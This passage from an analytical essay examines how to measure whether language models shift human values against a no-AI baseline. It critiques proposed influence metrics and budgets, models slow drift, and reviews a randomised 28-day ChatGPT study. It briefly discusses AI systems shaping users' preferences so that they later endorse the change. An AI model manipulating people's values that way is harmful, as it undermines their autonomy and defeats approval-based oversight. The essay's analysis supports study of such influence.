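| Systematic effects that fit a 10-point rise | From 2 to 18 points | From −17 to 37 points |

With a spread of 4 points, a rise of 10 is good evidence that something other than ordinary accidents contributed. A rise at least that large would occur in about a quarter of histories with a spread of 14, even if language models had no effect. The last row is the most useful because it gives a range of possible effects instead of a yes-or-no answer. With the wider spread, AI might have done anything from lowering the share by 17 points to raising it by 37.

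A gap that doesn't stand out is not evidence that AI had no influence. If language models tended to raise the share by 5 points and the spread was 4, the actual share would be 8 points or more above the no-AI average only about a quarter of the time, so this test would miss a real effect about three-quarters of the time.

The calculation also assumes that we know the no-AI average, which nobody can observe. If estimates of that average are typically wrong by 5 points, combining this error with the spread of 4 points gives a total uncertainty of √(4² + 5²), or about 6.4 points. A gap would then have to be about 12.5 points to stand out, so the 10-point rise would be too small.

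Averaging over many countries reduces the spread, but shared accidents limit the reduction. If accidents were independent across countries, the average over twenty countries would have a spread of 14/√20, or about 3 points, and an average rise of 10 points would be very hard to explain as chance. But a pandemic or a religious movement can affect many countries at once. If the accidental changes in any two countries had a correlation of 0.3, the spread of the average would be about 8 points, and a 10-point rise could again be due to chance.

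The greatest weakness is that the verdict depends on a model of how opinion moves, and forty years of surveys are barely enough to distinguish a weak pull from none. A company that wanted to show its chatbot was harmless could choose the random walk, which gives a wider spread, and a critic could choose a strong pull. It is fairest to report the result under both. If a gap is large even compared with the wider spread, the choice of model doesn't matter.

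### What an average leaves out

Existing technical proposals don't make this comparison with the spread. They compare AI's effect with an average.

Micah Carroll and three colleagues, in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, wanted to know how people's tastes would "naturally" change. Ideally, they would have studied users who could see all the available content and had full control over their own tastes. Since no such users exist, they defined natural preferences as those a user would develop with a recommender that picks at random. They then measured how far another recommender moves users away from these:

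*D* = Σₜ E[*x*ₜ · *u*ₜ − *x*ₜ · *n*ₜ].

Here *x*ₜ is the item the user picks at step *t*, *u*ₜ represents the user's preferences under the recommender, and *n*ₜ represents their natural preferences, the ones they would otherwise have had. Each product gives the item's value under one of these sets of preferences. *D* is therefore large when people enjoy what they are watching but would not have enjoyed it with their natural preferences.

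Random picks can lead the same user to many different tastes, and Carroll and colleagues average *D* over these outcomes. But *n*ₜ enters the formula only through a simple product, so only the average of the natural preferences affects the result. Suppose half of a user's natural histories lead to loving political videos, at +1, and half to hating them, at −1. The average is 0, so *D* is the same as if the user had stayed indifferent in every history.

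Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users over ten steps. A recommender trained to maximise long-run engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, but the items its users picked scored −1.09 when judged by the users' natural preferences. When the researchers trained it to respect users' natural and initial preferences as well, the natural-preference score rose to 4.57 and engagement fell to 5.28. They call the drop in engagement slight, though it is about 30 per cent. The improvement was almost as large when they trained the recommender on a model learned from users' past choices instead of on the simulated users.

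They intended the baseline to flag large departures from natural preferences for investigation, and they accept that the method will sometimes penalise harmless changes. That is a sensible use for an uncertain baseline. The random recommender has no obvious equivalent for chatbots, though, because a chatbot that chose its words at random would produce nonsense.

Kanwal and Tran are more ambitious, and propose a limit on influence. They write *θ*ₜ for a person's preferences at time *t*, *π* for the AI system's policy and *π*₀ for a reference policy, and define the gap between them as

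*Δ*(*t*) = *d*(E_π[*θ*ₜ], E_π₀[*θ*ₜ]),

where E is an average over the histories each policy might produce and *d* is a measure of distance. They would permit the AI's policy only if

Σₜ *Δ*(*t*) ≤ *B* and *Δ*(*t*) ≤ *δ*ₘₐₓ at every *t*.

*B* is a budget for the total influence, and *δ*ₘₐₓ is the largest gap allowed at any one time. Kanwal and Tran describe *δ*ₘₐₓ as a limit on the speed of change, but a system could open the largest permitted gap in a single step.

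When the reference policy leads to many histories, the formula still gives one number, because it averages them before measuring the distance. That makes it easy to apply over long horizons, but a gap of 10 points counts the same whether the reference histories typically lie 4 points from their average or 14. The formula also doesn't measure changes in the spread itself. Suppose the share naming obedience would be 20 per cent in half of the reference histories and 40 per cent in the other half, but 30 per cent in every history with AI, perhaps because everyone asks the same chatbot for advice. Both averages are 30 per cent, so *Δ* is zero, even though the share no longer varies between histories.

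Measuring the distance between whole distributions would correct this. One such measure, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average distance the shares in one set of histories would have to move to match those in the other. Here it is 10 points. Kanwal and Tran mention this measure for comparing two preference states that are themselves probability distributions, but not for comparing two sets of histories.

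Even a perfect measure of distance from a baseline would not show whether the influence was bad. If attitudes would have become crueller without AI, staying close to that baseline would not be a good result. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline without intervention is a poor guide where people's existing course involves addiction, discrimination or violence, and they suggest that a fair comparison for an AI tutor might be a human tutor.

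### Renewing the baseline

Researchers could get fairly definite answers by moving the branch point forward each year, since counterfactuals are more determinate over short horizons. Each January, they would ask what people would value by December if language models disappeared that month, instead of asking what people would value in 2052 had there been no language models since 2022.

One objection is that small, acceptable changes can add up to a large one that nobody examined. Suppose language models lower the share naming obedience by 0.2 points a year, and regulators tolerate any yearly change under one point. They would approve the change every year, and after thirty years the share would be 6 points lower.

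Kanwal and Tran's budget would catch this drift, but only if the baseline stays where it began. With a fixed branch point, the gap is 0.2 points in the first year, 0.4 in the second and so on, and the sum reaches 60 in year 24. If *B* were 60, the system would then have to stop or change. Renewing the baseline every January would keep it from becoming less definite with time, but each year would then contribute only 0.2. The thirty-year total would be 6, so the system would never come near its limit and the drift would go unnoticed.

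Keeping a running total seems to offer a way out. Let *V*ₖ be the average share in 2052 over worlds where language models remain for *k* years after the branch point and then disappear. Then

*V*₃₀ − *V*₀ = (*V*₁ − *V*₀) + (*V*₂ − *V*₁) + … + (*V*₃₀ − *V*₂₉).

The left-hand side is the systematic effect of thirty years of language models, and each bracket is what one more year of them adds. The equation is exact, but each bracket is an effect on the share in 2052, while a yearly comparison shows only the effect at the end of that year. If effects last, thirty yearly effects of 0.2 points add up to 6 points. If they fade as in the model with a pull of 0.1, about 2 points remain in 2052. If other people copy the change, the total could be more than 6. Researchers therefore need a few long comparisons as well as short ones, to show how effects persist.

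People's approval along the way cannot replace a fixed point of comparison either. Another of Kanwal and Tran's constraints requires that people not wish things had gone differently, judging by the preferences they have at the end. But the AI may have shaped those preferences. Carlsmith argues that someone who can brainwash a person into wanting only paperclips can probably also make that person see the brainwashing as enlightenment. Parents who have gradually stopped caring about obedience will probably approve of the change, whatever caused it.

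### A month of talking to a chatbot

Over short horizons, random assignment can provide a better baseline than a model. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang et al., 2026) reports a study with OpenAI that randomly assigned 981 people to talk to ChatGPT about personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Before and after the 28 days, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and could name more than one option.

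Overall, the share choosing AI rose from 25.4 to 31.9 per cent, and the share choosing a human fell from 82.1 to 76.5 per cent. Nobody in the study went without ChatGPT, so these changes over time don't show what would have happened otherwise. The difference between the groups is better evidence.

| Topic of conversation | Chose AI before | Chose AI after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6 per cent | 43.2 per cent | +11.6 points |
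| Open-ended | 24.9 per cent | 34.4 per cent | +9.5 points |
| Non-personal | 20.2 per cent | 19.0 per cent | −1.2 points |

The non-personal group shows roughly how the others' preferences would have changed if they had used ChatGPT only for impersonal matters. Chance events affected each person's month, but these mostly cancel out over hundreds of people, so the comparison estimates a systematic effect. It can't show what any particular participant would have preferred in the other group.

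But the personal and non-personal groups already differed by 11 points before the study began, which is more than random assignment would usually produce with about 330 people in each. Fewer than two-fifths of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained in the analysis, and perhaps those who disliked confiding in a machine were more likely to leave the personal group. Shi and colleagues adjusted for initial preferences and still found that the odds of choosing AI afterwards were three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal one.

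Two of their shorter experiments did include a comparison without AI. Participants spent five minutes describing an emotional experience to either a chatbot or a human stranger. Assignment was random, except that the software moved people to the chatbot if no human partner became available within three minutes. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to a chatbot said they would choose AI over a stranger next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a person. The difference appeared whether people had originally wanted a chatbot or a human.

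### When everyone influences everyone

A larger and longer trial of this kind would still not answer the no-AI question. Random assignment works when what happens to one participant doesn't affect the others, so that the control group lives as it would have without the treatment. This condition fails in a whole society. If somebody starts confiding in ChatGPT instead of a friend, the friend's life changes too, even if the friend never uses a chatbot. People who avoid language models still read what the models have written, hear from relatives who use them, and vote in the same elections as their users.

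A simple model shows how misleading a trial could then be. Suppose that using a chatbot directly lowers a person's regard for obedience by 2 points on some scale, and that everybody also adopts 80 per cent of the average change in the society around them. If *d* is the direct effect and *c* the fraction people adopt from others, the average change when everyone uses chatbots is

*d* / (1 − *c*) = 2 / (1 − 0.8) = 10 points.

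If only half the population used chatbots, the average change would be 5 points, with 6 among users and 4 among non-users. A trial comparing the two groups would find a difference of 2 points. It would find the same difference if hardly anyone or nearly everyone used chatbots, because other people influence users and non-users equally. The trial would be correct about the effect of one person's use, but it would underestimate the effect on the society by a factor of five, because a 2-point effect on half the population averages 1 point, not 5. If people instead tended to react against those around them, the trial would overestimate the effect on the society.

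Kanwal and Tran recognise that people's preferences evolve together and that one can't treat a population as a collection of separate individuals. But their formula for limiting influence includes no method for separating the direct effect from the shared one.

In principle, researchers could randomise whole countries. If ten countries allowed language models, ten banned them, and each country's possible histories had a spread of 4 points, the difference between the group averages would have a standard error of about 1.8 points, so an effect of 4 points would usually be visible after thirty years. With a spread of 14 points, the effect would have to be more than 12 points to be visible. Even if governments agreed to the experiment, a country that banned chatbots would still import films, textbooks, religious movements and political ideas from countries that used them. The experiment would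 therefore show what happens when a country abstains while others use language models, not what would have happened if nobody had released any.
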